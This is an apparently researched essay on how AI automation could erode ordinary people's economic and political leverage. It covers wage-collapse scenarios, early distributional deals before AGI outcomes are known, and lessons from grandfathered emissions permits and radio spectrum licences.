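People can now strike, boycott companies or refuse to work in industries they dislike. They also steer the economy by shopping, since consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. Most would lose both kinds of influence if they lost their wages to AI. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but control an ever smaller part of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even as the economy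 booms.

Both outcomes assume that human work stops being scarce. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model when that would happen. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do a growing share of them. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another. While enough tasks still need people, automation can raise wages, because human labour is the bottleneck in a more productive economy. But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and eventually there may be so many workers for those tasks that people compete with machines for the same work and their wage falls to what a machine would earn. Investment counteracts this, because more capital makes labour scarce again.

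| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | They grow roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

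With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages collapse to a little over a third of their initial level and stay there. In the two AGI scenarios, output then grows by 18% a year, so labour's share of output shrinks towards zero.

Korinek and Suh also consider an economy that never runs out of tasks for people. With their parameters, wages and output can grow together if machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and labour then keeps a lasting share of output. Above 18%, wages stagnate and the labour share goes to zero. Between those rates, wages rise forever but more slowly than output, so the labour share should also go to zero. (They state that it goes to one, but this contradicts their own growth rates and looks like a slip.) People could therefore get steadily richer while their relative economic leverage disappeared.

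Slow automation protects wages less in some extensions of the model. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. But society can reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

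The model leaves out how capital ownership is distributed. Its single representative household both works and owns the capital, so a collapse in wages does not impoverish anyone. Real households that own little capital would lose most of their income if wages collapsed.

### What the labour share shows so far

Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, calls the labour share a barometer of the contest between labour and capital. On Phillips's measure, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It had been between 54% and 57% for most of the years since 2010. According to Main Street Independent, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. *Business Sector* (FRED, 2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows the labour share falling at an annual rate of 2.9% in the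 third quarter, after falling at 4.9% in the second. Profits per unit of output rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter, the fastest increase since late 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

These figures are consistent with workers losing leverage, but older causes can explain much of the decline. GDN Online cites weaker unions and globalisation. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Employers also still need people, since pay and benefits still make up about half of US income.

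The data do not yet distinguish between Korinek and Suh's scenarios. The labour share falls slightly even under business as usual, and wages rise before they collapse in the baseline AGI scenario. A year of strong wage growth would therefore be weak evidence that workers will keep their bargaining power.

### Taxes, force and votes

Governments also depend on people for taxes, as Huang and Manning stress. In the United States, income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly out of their wages, supply most federal revenue. AI companies' profits might one day fund the state instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", whose rulers have income such as oil revenue, so they need little taxation and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

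Norway is an obvious counterexample, with vast oil revenue and a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions built early can survive a change in how the state is funded. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when the state no longer needs taxes on their wages.

The fiscal argument also raises a problem for entitlements. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxes AI and hands out the proceeds, people would depend on the government instead of on companies. The government could then pressure them by threatening to cut their payments, and they would have no tax revenue to withhold in response. This is a stronger objection to benefits that a government can stop at will than to assets that people hold in their own names, although a government can confiscate those too.

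Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Soldiers and police have friends and relatives in the crowd, so they may stop obeying a government that mistreats the population. Autonomous weapons would not have such ties. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments predict and stop unrest before it becomes dangerous. Such weapons and surveillance would strengthen the state against AI companies as well as its own citizens, since a company cannot defend a data centre against an army, though much would depend on whether the state or a company controlled the state's AI systems.

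Votes seem a more durable source of bargaining power than work, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. As long as elections decide who governs, a majority that lives on public payments can vote out politicians who cut those payments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but give voters less control over the government. Politicians might rely on AI systems to choose and draft laws, until voters could no longer follow what the government was doing. A government that did not need its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also risk less by restricting their rights.

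How much comfort votes offer therefore depends on whether the four kinds of leverage would fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80% chance of lasting. The chance of losing all four would be 0.16% if they were independent, but 20% if they could only be lost together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they are connected. Companies that gain economic power can use it to lobby and shape public opinion, and win rules that let them automate further.

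That feedback may also run the other way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Early mass layoffs might interrupt it, because millions of angry voters could restrict automation while companies and governments still depended on the people who had kept their jobs. For this to happen, the losses would have to be visible early, and in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario they are not.

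### People who already live without wages

As Trammell and Ho point out, rich countries already support many people who cannot threaten to strike. These countries spend an average of around 8% of GDP on public pensions, and additional money on disabled people, some of whom have never had a job. Nash's formula would give these people no more than their fallback, because it assumes that each side cares only about its own payoff. Voters and families evidently care about more than that, which is a good reason to set the fallback in an automated economy well above zero.

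The usual reply is that pensioners vote and belong to working families. If the state cut pensions, many workers would have to support their parents themselves. Pensioners can also say they earned their benefits over decades of work, a claim that unions once turned into binding contracts.

The protections people get from votes, working relatives and earned pensions would not all weaken together. Everyone in an automated economy could still have a vote, which is a reason for hope, provided that elections still have power. The outlook for the other two is more worrying. If hardly anyone works, few people would have a working relative to support them, and a person born in 2040 may never earn a pension by paying into one.

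Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much people receive from generosity alone when they have neither votes nor relatives in the donor country. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income to people abroad, many of whom are far poorer than the pensioners at home. Citizens of the countries where AI's owners pay tax could reasonably hope for much more. But a call-centre worker in Nairobi who loses their job to an AI system in a Virginia data centre has no vote in American elections, which puts that worker uncomfortably close to the position of a foreign aid recipient.

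## Agreements that can only be made before the outcome is known

A homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Both sides gain from the contract because neither knows what will happen. Once they know, one of them has no reason to sign. In March 2026 Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that some agreements about the world after AGI work the same way, so people must make them early or never. If so, waiting hurts even people who keep their leverage, because they lose the chance to agree once they learn more.

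### Three kinds of deal

Some of these deals are about who gets the larger share. For example, the United States and China might agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise get more.

Other agreements depend on how large the total will be. In Moorhouse's example, the economy is equally likely to stay small or become very large, and Annie and Bob will each own 10 units in the small economy or 100 in the large one. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob is more afraid of being poor, so he values his uncertain holding the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the economy becomes large, in exchange for 8 from her if it stays small. Annie's average rises to 66, and Bob now values his holding the same as a guaranteed 35.5.

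People can also make deals about moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben each hold 50 units of resources and agree that a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct. Ava believes that if it is, each unit could do a hundred times as much good, while Ben values resources equally either way. Ben could promise Ava all 50 of his units if the theory proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. This nearly doubles Ava's expected impact by her own measure and slightly increases the resources Ben can expect to hold. They would need a judge to decide whether the theory is correct, and Moorhouse suggests an AI model they both trust.

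### Why two rivals might agree to share

In Moorhouse's main example, two great powers each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is four tenfold increases better than losing, so an even chance of winning is worth two, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

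If one side's chance of winning is p, its gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units, and the other side's is worth 10^(4(1 − p)). Each side will accept any deal that gives it more than its gamble is worth. The surplus they can bargain over is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets its minimum.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | It needs at least | Weaker side needs at least | Surplus |
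|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The stronger side accepts an even split only while the gamble is worth no more than 5,000 to it, which is true up to a chance of winning of about 92%. An even split is therefore possible only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but the terms become very unequal. With a 99% chance of winning, the stronger side will accept no less than about 91% of everything.

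The surplus tends to shrink over time, even though the odds may become more equal. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning now and will have either a 95% or a 65% chance next year, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 today and will be either 3,689 or 9,577 next year, which averages 6,633. The average falls because a step towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal step towards even odds increases it. Moorhouse proves that this holds from any starting odds, as long as both sides already use all the information they have.

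The weaker side has more reason to hurry. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the weaker one gets 4,211 units by signing today and 3,330 on average by waiting a year. The stronger one gets 5,789 today and 6,670 on average by waiting, so it may prefer to hold out. But since both dislike risk, the weaker side can get an early deal by accepting less than half the surplus. Here, a split of 6,700 for the stronger side and 3,300 for the weaker one would suit both better than waiting.

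Neither power could take the other to court, and whichever gained a clear lead would be tempted to break the agreement. Moorhouse suggests that the two could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. He is unsure whether this would work but more hopeful than not. A reader of Forethought's newsletter summary was less hopeful, because powerful parties have often broken their promises. One commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum version of the same summary, would rather the two countries build a single shared AI system than divide the future into two camps that might fight. Another, Michael Dickens, said that countries willing to cooperate this much should agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe.

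### Rules chosen before people know their place

An older argument about constitutions bears more directly on what citizens will get, which a treaty between two governments does not specify. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how a self-interested person would choose the rules by which a group makes decisions. Because this person cannot tell whether they will win or lose later votes, they gain nothing by favouring a particular class and prefer rules that work well for someone who sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

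Buchanan later compared this to card players settling the rules before anyone deals. In *Rawls on Justice as Fairness*, a 1972 review, he points out that they would reject a rule that made the winner of the first round win every later round. Even self-interested players would do so, because none of them knows who will win the first round.

The book under review was by the philosopher John Rawls, whose better-known version of this idea is a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls imagines people agreeing on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their personal characteristics and social circumstances. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi had argued that they would maximise people's combined welfare. Either way, real people can use the result to judge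 what would be fair, but a billionaire who already knows he is rich has no selfish reason to agree to it.

People actually experience the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock describe. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, explains that Rawls's veil hides which person you will be, while real constitutional rules usually make it uncertain who will gain. For example, under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise may no longer be in office to receive it. Buchanan likewise thought that delaying a rule, or intending it to last a long time, could make people less sure where their interests lie. An entitlement law passed now but taking effect in 2040 would benefit from some of this uncertainty.

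Vermeule also mentions delegates to the US Constitutional Convention who argued for weighing the interests of every class fairly because their own descendants would end up in all of them. That was a reasonable prediction in an economy where people could rise by working and heirs could squander a farm. If AI does the work and owners pass their shares to their children, today's owners can be much more confident about which class their grandchildren will belong to.

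Buchanan and Tullock recognized this limit. They wrote that a dominant group that is sure of its position "would never rationally choose" rules giving others an equal part in government, at least on economic grounds. They thought their analysis had little relevance to a society split into fixed groups with one clearly dominant, though it could apply to a diverse society in which people move between groups. By 1972 Buchanan had conceded that people can often identify their interests even over long periods, and will act on them. An essay published by Liberty Fund (2013) adds that people can often work out what they would gain or lose from a proposed change of rules. A post on the economics site Econlib (2010) goes further, contending that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages.

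Vermeule argues that uncertainty also gives officials less reason to act at all, because they cannot tell whether they will benefit from a decision. Similarly, a law that might help anyone may have no group willing to spend years campaigning for it.

### Who is still at risk

This argument helps ordinary people only if the owners of AI also have something to fear. Suppose the owners expect to end up with 10,000 units but see a 1% chance that an angry public will leave them with 1. By Moorhouse's formula, they would give up almost 9% of their wealth to remove that risk. Most of that 9% comes from assuming logarithmic utility and a near-total loss. Owners who cared only about their average wealth would give up just 1%.

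A less drastic threat may be more realistic. If owners see a 10% chance of a law that takes half their stock, as Senator Sanders proposes, they would give up at most 6.7% of it to remove the risk if they have logarithmic utility, or 5% if they care only about the average outcome. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want a public fund as insurance against regulation. If that is right, it is a hopeful sign, because owners would want such insurance only if they feared regulation.

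In return, the public would have to promise not to take more later. Owners may doubt that promise, because a later legislature can usually repeal an earlier one's laws. Both sides would need some assurance that the deal would survive.

The leading AI companies also face risks from one another, since none can be sure of staying ahead. They could each pledge part of their future profits to a common pool, which would pay the companies that fall behind as well as the public. Founders with most of their wealth in one company should find this attractive. Investors who own shares in all the companies should care much less, because their portfolios already protect them if one company overtakes another. They would still have reason to worry about a tax on the whole industry.

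Governments differ in a similar way. The United States and China may both be unsure which of them will lead, but a country with no major AI company, few chips and little money already knows it will probably depend on someone else's technology. It has little to offer in a deal between the leaders unless it controls something they need.

Well-paid professionals may be the most useful allies for people with little. A lawyer or programmer has savings and political influence today, but doesn't know whether AI will make them richer or replace them. Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, argue that support for the welfare state is broader and opinion less polarised when people with low incomes and people at high economic risk are distinct groups. AI could separate these groups by threatening office workers who have never needed public support while leaving poorly paid carers'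 jobs fairly safe.

Agreement on public insurance may not last once people learn their own risks. *An Introduction to Big Data and the Welfare State* (Iversen and Rehm, 2022) argues that uncertainty used to lead people to agree on such insurance, and that better information now divides them. Someone who learns that their own risk is low has less reason to share the cost of everyone else's. A programmer who would vote for a generous guarantee in 2026 might vote against it in 2032 if AI has replaced most other programmers but left this one with a large salary and a large tax bill.

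People who already have low wages and no savings are in a weaker bargaining position. They know now that they own no share of AI. They would gain from almost any guaranteed minimum, but they have little to offer in return except their votes and the work that employers still need. Their best chance may be a rule that also insures people who are better off.

### When uncertainty makes people refuse

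Not knowing who will gain can also prevent a good agreement. Consider an example with 100 voters, adapted from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991). A reform would make 60 of them $200 richer and 40 of them $200 poorer. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will benefit, so they know they will win. The other 20 winners and all 40 losers work elsewhere, and nobody can tell them apart.

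Each of those 60 uncertain voters has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing $200, an average loss of about $67. They vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. If everyone had known their own result, it would have passed by the same margin, because 60 people would have gained from it.

Fernandez and Rodrik show that uncertainty can also help pass a reform that most people later regret. But voters can repeal such a reform once they see how it affects them, whereas if they reject a good reform, they don't find out how it would have affected them. Over time, this favours the status quo. The argument also fits trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders.

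The voters in this example don't mind risk, and the reform makes their incomes less certain. An income floor makes incomes more certain, so people who fear losing their jobs might vote for it even if they expected to pay slightly more than they received. The objection applies more strongly to a proposal that workers exchange a familiar pension for shares in AI companies. They might refuse now even if most of them would eventually profit, because none of them could be sure of being among the winners.

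### Unwise choices and unenforceable promises

Moorhouse takes seriously the worry that people who understand too little will make deals and later realise that their reasoning was bad from the start. Losing money doesn't by itself make a deal bad, since insuring a house that never burns down may still have been sensible. But people might sell most of their claim on future wealth because they can't imagine needing it, much as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s. If their labour is no longer worth much, they cannot earn the money back.

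Private deals are also hard to enforce. If people stake money they already have, an independent party can hold it until the outcome is known. But much of a person's future wealth may come from a public distribution that no law has yet created. Moorhouse notes that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If the new resources are public property that nobody can sell, people could trade only political influence, and most democracies forbid selling votes.

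These rules affect rich and poor differently. Someone with $10 million can stake part of it today to insure against many possible futures, but someone whose only prospect is a dividend in 2040 has nothing to stake. The legal barrier protects that person from selling the dividend too cheaply, but also keeps them from using it to buy insurance. This is a reason for governments to negotiate early deals on behalf of their citizens rather than leave individuals to make their own.

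### What the guardrails cost

Moorhouse proposes several guardrails for early deals and admits that none is watertight. Each would also prevent some good deals.

| Guardrail | How it would help | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding | Only people who grasp what they are giving up could sign | Someone must set the pass mark, and people who fail cannot buy protection |
| Cap on stakes, such as 10% of a person's future claim | A foolish deal could not ruin anyone | People could not insure themselves fully |
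| Power to void deals | People could escape deals that were unwise when they signed | Partners could not rely on the deal, so they would offer worse terms |
| Limits on use | Winners could not spend their gains on weapons, for example | Someone must decide what counts as harm and enforce the limits |

The loss from a cap depends on how bad things would be without a deal. If the cap applied to Annie and Bob, she could promise him at most 1 of the 10 units she would have in the small economy. At the same price as before, he would pay her 3.75 units in the large one. His position would then be worth as much to him as a guaranteed 32.5 units, instead of 35.5, so the cap would remove about three-quarters of his gain from the deal.

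But a similar cap would do far less harm in the example of the two powers. If the winner had to hand over only 10% of its 10,000 units, each side would face an even chance of ending up with 9,000 or about 1,000. Each would value that gamble as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 under no deal and 5,000 under an even split. Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand units, because the loser would otherwise have almost nothing. Ordinary people who expect a very low fallback are in a position closer to that loser's than to Bob's, so even a small early promise could benefit them greatly.

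Courts can already cancel contracts that someone signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair. Moorhouse would consider broader grounds for cancelling, but judges would have to distinguish poor reasoning from bad luck. The winners would also have a motive to abuse the rule. A company that promised 5% of its profits and later became enormously rich could claim that its directors had not understood what they were giving away. Letting only individuals cancel contracts would prevent this, but companies would then promise less.

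Moorhouse also suggests that the parties could agree to let a future AI model void a deal it judged unwise. In a comment on the forum post, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks why parties who trust future systems that much shouldn't agree now only on general principles and let wiser actors fill in the terms. This would require much less foresight than a detailed contract, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled the system interpreting those principles. If that were an AI company that was party to the deal, people would be relying on the company to decide what it owed them.

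## How early rules favour those already in place: emissions permits and radio spectrum

People who could block a new scheme usually want something in return for letting it pass. Governments have often compensated them through grandfathering, which means giving rights under a new rule to those who already used the resource, usually for free. The word comes from laws that southern US states began passing in the 1890s to keep Black citizens from voting. These laws imposed literacy tests and other hurdles but exempted men whose ancestors could vote before Black men won that right.

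Emissions permits and radio frequencies are two of the best-documented modern cases. In both, governments gave away rights worth billions and later tried to get some of them back.

### Buying consent with free permits

By the late 1980s, Americans were worried about acid rain from coal-fired power plants. In 1990 Congress capped the plants' total emissions of sulphur dioxide and divided the cap into permits for one ton each. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed had to buy more, and a plant that cut its emissions could sell its spares. From 2000 the cap was 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

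The government could have auctioned the permits. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) explains that power companies and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed an auction, and that politicians valued having free permits to hand out. The government allocated most permits based on past emissions, but members of Congress also fought for extra ones for plants in their own districts, according to InvestSMART.

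The law passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11. Emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 5.1 million in 2010, although cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal explains about a third of the early reductions. Schmalensee and Stavins put the benefits, mostly to human health, at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, and the costs at no more than $2 billion. If the law could not have passed without free permits, giving them away was well worth it for the public.

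Economists had another reason not to worry about free permits. If permits are easy to trade, they end up with whoever values them most, so the first allocation has little effect on the cost of cutting pollution. It mainly affects who gets richer, which was a side issue in sulphur policy but is the main issue in dividing the wealth from AI.

### Why a free permit still raises prices

A company can sell a free permit, so it gives up as much money by using that permit as by using one it bought. *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) applies this to electricity in Europe's carbon market. A typical coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant 0.48 tonnes. At €20 a tonne, the coal plant uses €17 of permits per megawatt-hour and the gas plant €9.60.

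Suppose a coal plant is the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, and would sell a megawatt-hour for €40 if there were no permits. Once it has permits, it could switch off and sell the €17 worth it would have used to generate that megawatt-hour, so it won't run for less than €57. In a competitive market, every other plant then gets €57 too.

| Plant | Rise in price | Value of permits it uses | Gain if it buys them | Gain if they are free |
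|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | €17 | €17 | €0 | €17 |
| Gas | €17 | €9.60 | €7.40 | €17 |
| Nuclear | €17 | €0 | €17 | €17 (it needs none) |

Customers pay €17 more whether or not the permits are free. None of these plants needs free permits to protect its profits. The coal plant would need some if a gas plant set the price. The price would then rise by only €9.60, and the coal plant would lose €7.40 if it bought all its permits. Free permits for about 44% of its emissions would cover that loss.

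Using German and Dutch prices from 2005, Sijm and colleagues estimated that power companies passed on 60% to 100% of the permits' value to customers. Their model of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands suggests that free permits added €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion a year to profits, an estimate they offer only as an order of magnitude. In September 2005, Germans debated whether companies should charge customers for permits that had cost nothing. The companies became more cautious for a while, then publicly defended the practice and resumed it.

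In 1990, American lawmakers expected to avoid such windfalls because regulators then set electricity prices according to what companies actually spent. Nobody sets the prices of AI services that way, so free rights for AI companies would probably work more like the European permits.

### What Europe still gives away

The European Union's emissions trading scheme began in 2005 and gave away almost all its permits until 2012. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), governments based the amounts on past emissions and gave many companies more than they needed, especially once the 2008 recession cut production. Permit prices then fell sharply.

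Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits, because they can pass the cost on to customers. Ten poorer member states could make an exception to help modernise their power plants, and eight did. Most of the money went into refurbishing coal plants, and electricity in those eight states became cleaner much more slowly than in countries without the exception.

Heavy industry kept its free permits because it might move production to countries with weaker climate rules. Under EU law these permits are "transitional and exceptional", but they still make up 43% of the total (Dwyer, *Q&A*, 2026). Companies buy the other 57% at auctions, which raised about €43 billion in 2025. Under the latest rules, free permits will cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average (European Commission, *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*, 2026).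 Since 2013 the scheme has raised more than €270 billion and given away permits worth about €255 billion (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026).

Lawmakers could not know how much the permits they gave away would be worth. In 2020 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch valued the 6.3 billion free permits planned for 2021 to 2030 at about €165 billion (*EU carbon market report underlines the need to end pollution handouts*). The price of a permit passed €80 the following year, which would make the same number worth about €500 billion.

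The law requires free permits for steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser to end by 2034, S&P Global reports, as a carbon charge on imports replaces them as protection for these industries. In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 2038 for companies that invest in cutting their emissions.

Industry has also won more free permits for the years before then. More than twenty years after the scheme began, governments are still giving industry free permits to win its consent. National governments approved updated rules in June in return for a promise of more free permits, according to *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026). In July the Commission proposed extra permits worth €6 billion for 2026 to 2030. By November, negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 120 million permits worth more than €10 billion, according to *EU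 institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (EUbusiness, 2026).

### Rewards for polluting

When free permits follow past emissions, a company that polluted heavily gets more than one that cleaned up early. Companies also have a reason to keep polluting if they expect the government to update the emissions figures it uses to allocate permits. Suppose a company's free permits for each of the next five years will equal its average annual emissions over the three years ending this year. Emitting an extra tonne this year uses up one permit, worth €20, but raises the average by a third of a tonne. That brings in 1.67 extra permits over the five years, worth about €33, so the company gains about €13.

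New companies have no past emissions, so they would have to buy the permits that their established competitors get free. Most European governments therefore set aside free permits for new plants in the scheme's early years. This was fairer to newcomers, but Germany gave a new coal plant about twice as many permits per unit of electricity as a new gas plant, which subsidised the dirtier choice.

Plants that closed usually lost their permits, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. A later rule halved a factory's free permits if its output fell below half its past level. Frédéric Branger and colleagues found in 2015 that cement makers facing weak demand had raised output in 2012 just enough to stay above that threshold.

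Rules about AI could have similar effects. If a law promised companies larger tax breaks for owning more computing capacity on a certain date, they would rush to build data centres before then. A subsidy for every job an employer kept might preserve jobs that involved no work.

### From free licences to a $10 billion buy-back

The United States has licensed radio stations since 1912, and a 1927 law let regulators choose among applicants. The winners paid nothing for their frequencies. When several applicants wanted the same licence, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator since 1934, held hearings to decide who would serve the public best. The hearings were slow, and good lawyers and political connections helped. The winner could later sell the station for far more than its equipment was worth, because the buyer was also paying for the licence.

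In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the government sell frequencies to the highest bidder, as it might sell land. When he presented the idea to the FCC that year, one commissioner asked him whether it was all a big joke.

When mobile phones arrived in the early 1980s, the FCC created two licences for each area and reserved one for the local telephone company. It planned to award the other through hearings, but received so many applications that it switched to lotteries. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people with no plans to run a phone network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. The lotteries gave outsiders the same chance as insiders, but the public received nothing for the licences. Phone companies spent years buying them from the winners.

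Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten nationwide paging licences, and auctions have since raised more than $200 billion. But television stations kept the frequencies they already had, and by 2012 wireless companies badly wanted some of them.

Congress then authorised the FCC to buy the frequencies back. Television stations competed in one auction to give up their rights for the lowest price, and wireless companies bid in another for the frequencies this would free. The sale would go ahead only if the wireless companies' bids covered the cost. In 2016 the FCC first tried to free 126 megahertz, for which the stations wanted $86 billion and the wireless companies offered about $23 billion. It lowered its target three times, to 84 megahertz, and TVNewsCheck's *Incentive Auction Ending At $18 Billion* reports that the stations' price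 fell to $10.05 billion.

The wireless companies paid $19.8 billion, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Announces the Results of the $19.8 Billion Broadcast Incentive Auction*. More than $6 billion of this went towards reducing the federal deficit (Fortune, 2017). Congress also set aside $2.75 billion, mainly for stations that had to change channels (FCC). The 175 winning stations received about $57 million each on average, and 133 of them planned to stay on air by sharing another station's channel (Media Confidential, 2017).

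Seizing the frequencies would have punished the wrong people, though it may seem outrageous to pay $10 billion for rights that the government had given away. Many of the stations' owners had bought them from someone else at a price that included the licence, so the original holders had already taken the windfall. Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, called this problem the "transitional gains trap" in 1975. It already applies to AI companies, because anyone who buys their shares today pays for the profits that investors expect.

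### Why some rights were easier to take back

| Free right | What the law said | What happened | What holders got in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur permits | They were not property | New rules made them nearly worthless by 2012 | Nothing |
| EU permits for power companies | They were free for set periods | Most companies had to buy them from 2013 | Nothing, in most countries |
| EU permits for heavy industry | They were "transitional" | The planned end in 2034 may move to 2038 | They still receive free permits |
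| A second US television channel for digital broadcasts | Stations had to return one channel by the end of 2006, with exceptions | They did so by June 2009 | They kept the other channel |
| US television licences | They lasted eight years and gave no ownership | Some stations sold their rights in 2016 and 2017 | $10.05 billion |

Under American law, neither sulphur permits nor radio licences were property, yet broadcasters received billions and holders of sulphur permits received nothing. Property status therefore explains little of this difference.

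The sulphur permits lost almost all their value even though the government never confiscated them. Their price rose above $1,200 in 2005, partly because the government was planning a stricter cap. When a court struck down that plan in 2008, the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement plan limited trading between states, which left the permits with almost no use, and by 2012 they sold for 56 cents. A full year's permits, worth more than $10 billion at the peak price, were now worth about $5 million. A public entitlement could lose its value in the same way. A future government could leave everyone's AI shares in place but change the tax or company rules until the shares paid almost nothing.

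Even a right with a fixed term can be close to permanent in practice. Television licences run for eight years, but since 1996 the FCC has had to renew the licence of any station that has served the public and committed no serious violations.

A scheduled end can work, though it often comes late. The 2006 deadline for broadcasters to return a television channel didn't apply in areas where too few homes could receive digital broadcasts. Congress eventually set a firm date, helped households pay for converter boxes and, after one last delay, got the channels back. Auctioning the freed frequencies raised about $19 billion.

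The EU succeeded in moving power companies to auctioned permits, as they could not easily move abroad and could pass their costs on to customers. The shift has been harder with steelmakers, which can threaten to move production abroad. AI companies resemble steelmakers because they can move much of their computing to another country.

The last option is to buy the holders out. The FCC could do this because mobile companies valued the frequencies more than the television stations did, and that difference funded the buy-out. A share in an AI company pays the same dividend whoever owns it, so there would be no such difference to draw on. The public would have to pay roughly the full market value, which would be highest if AI had succeeded. This is a strong reason not to promise present owners a permanent right that the public may later want back.

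### Who would be grandfathered in a settlement over AI

Existing shareholders are the most obvious group that early rules could favour. If a settlement gave the public a stake in AI companies and promised never to take more, it would protect the shareholders' remaining shares from later claims. Those shares are currently subject to whatever taxes future legislatures impose.

Rich countries would benefit if an international agreement used current output or computing capacity as its baseline. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output with about 4% of its people, while India produces less than 4% with almost 18%. A global fund shared among countries in proportion to current output would pay the average American around thirty times as much as the average Indian. The United States might refuse to sign an agreement with any other baseline, just as heavy polluters might have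 refused to join a carbon market that ignored their past emissions.

Present citizens could also reserve benefits for themselves. In 1980, Alaska's legislature planned to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. A resident of 21 years would have received $1,050 and a newcomer $50. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982, and Alaska paid everyone the same amount instead. The court was protecting Americans who moved from another state, so the ruling gives future immigrants less reason to expect the same protection, and people not yet born could not bring a case.

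### Whether anyone would agree without concessions

Defenders of grandfathering say that the alternative is usually no law at all, which would leave present holders with everything. The sulphur programme supports them, and so does an American climate bill from 2009. President Obama had proposed auctioning every permit, but the bill that reached the House of Representatives gave most of them away at first. Even so, opponents called it "cap-and-tax", and it passed by only 219 votes to 212 before the Senate abandoned it. Free permits may sometimes be necessary to pass a law, but they are not always enough.

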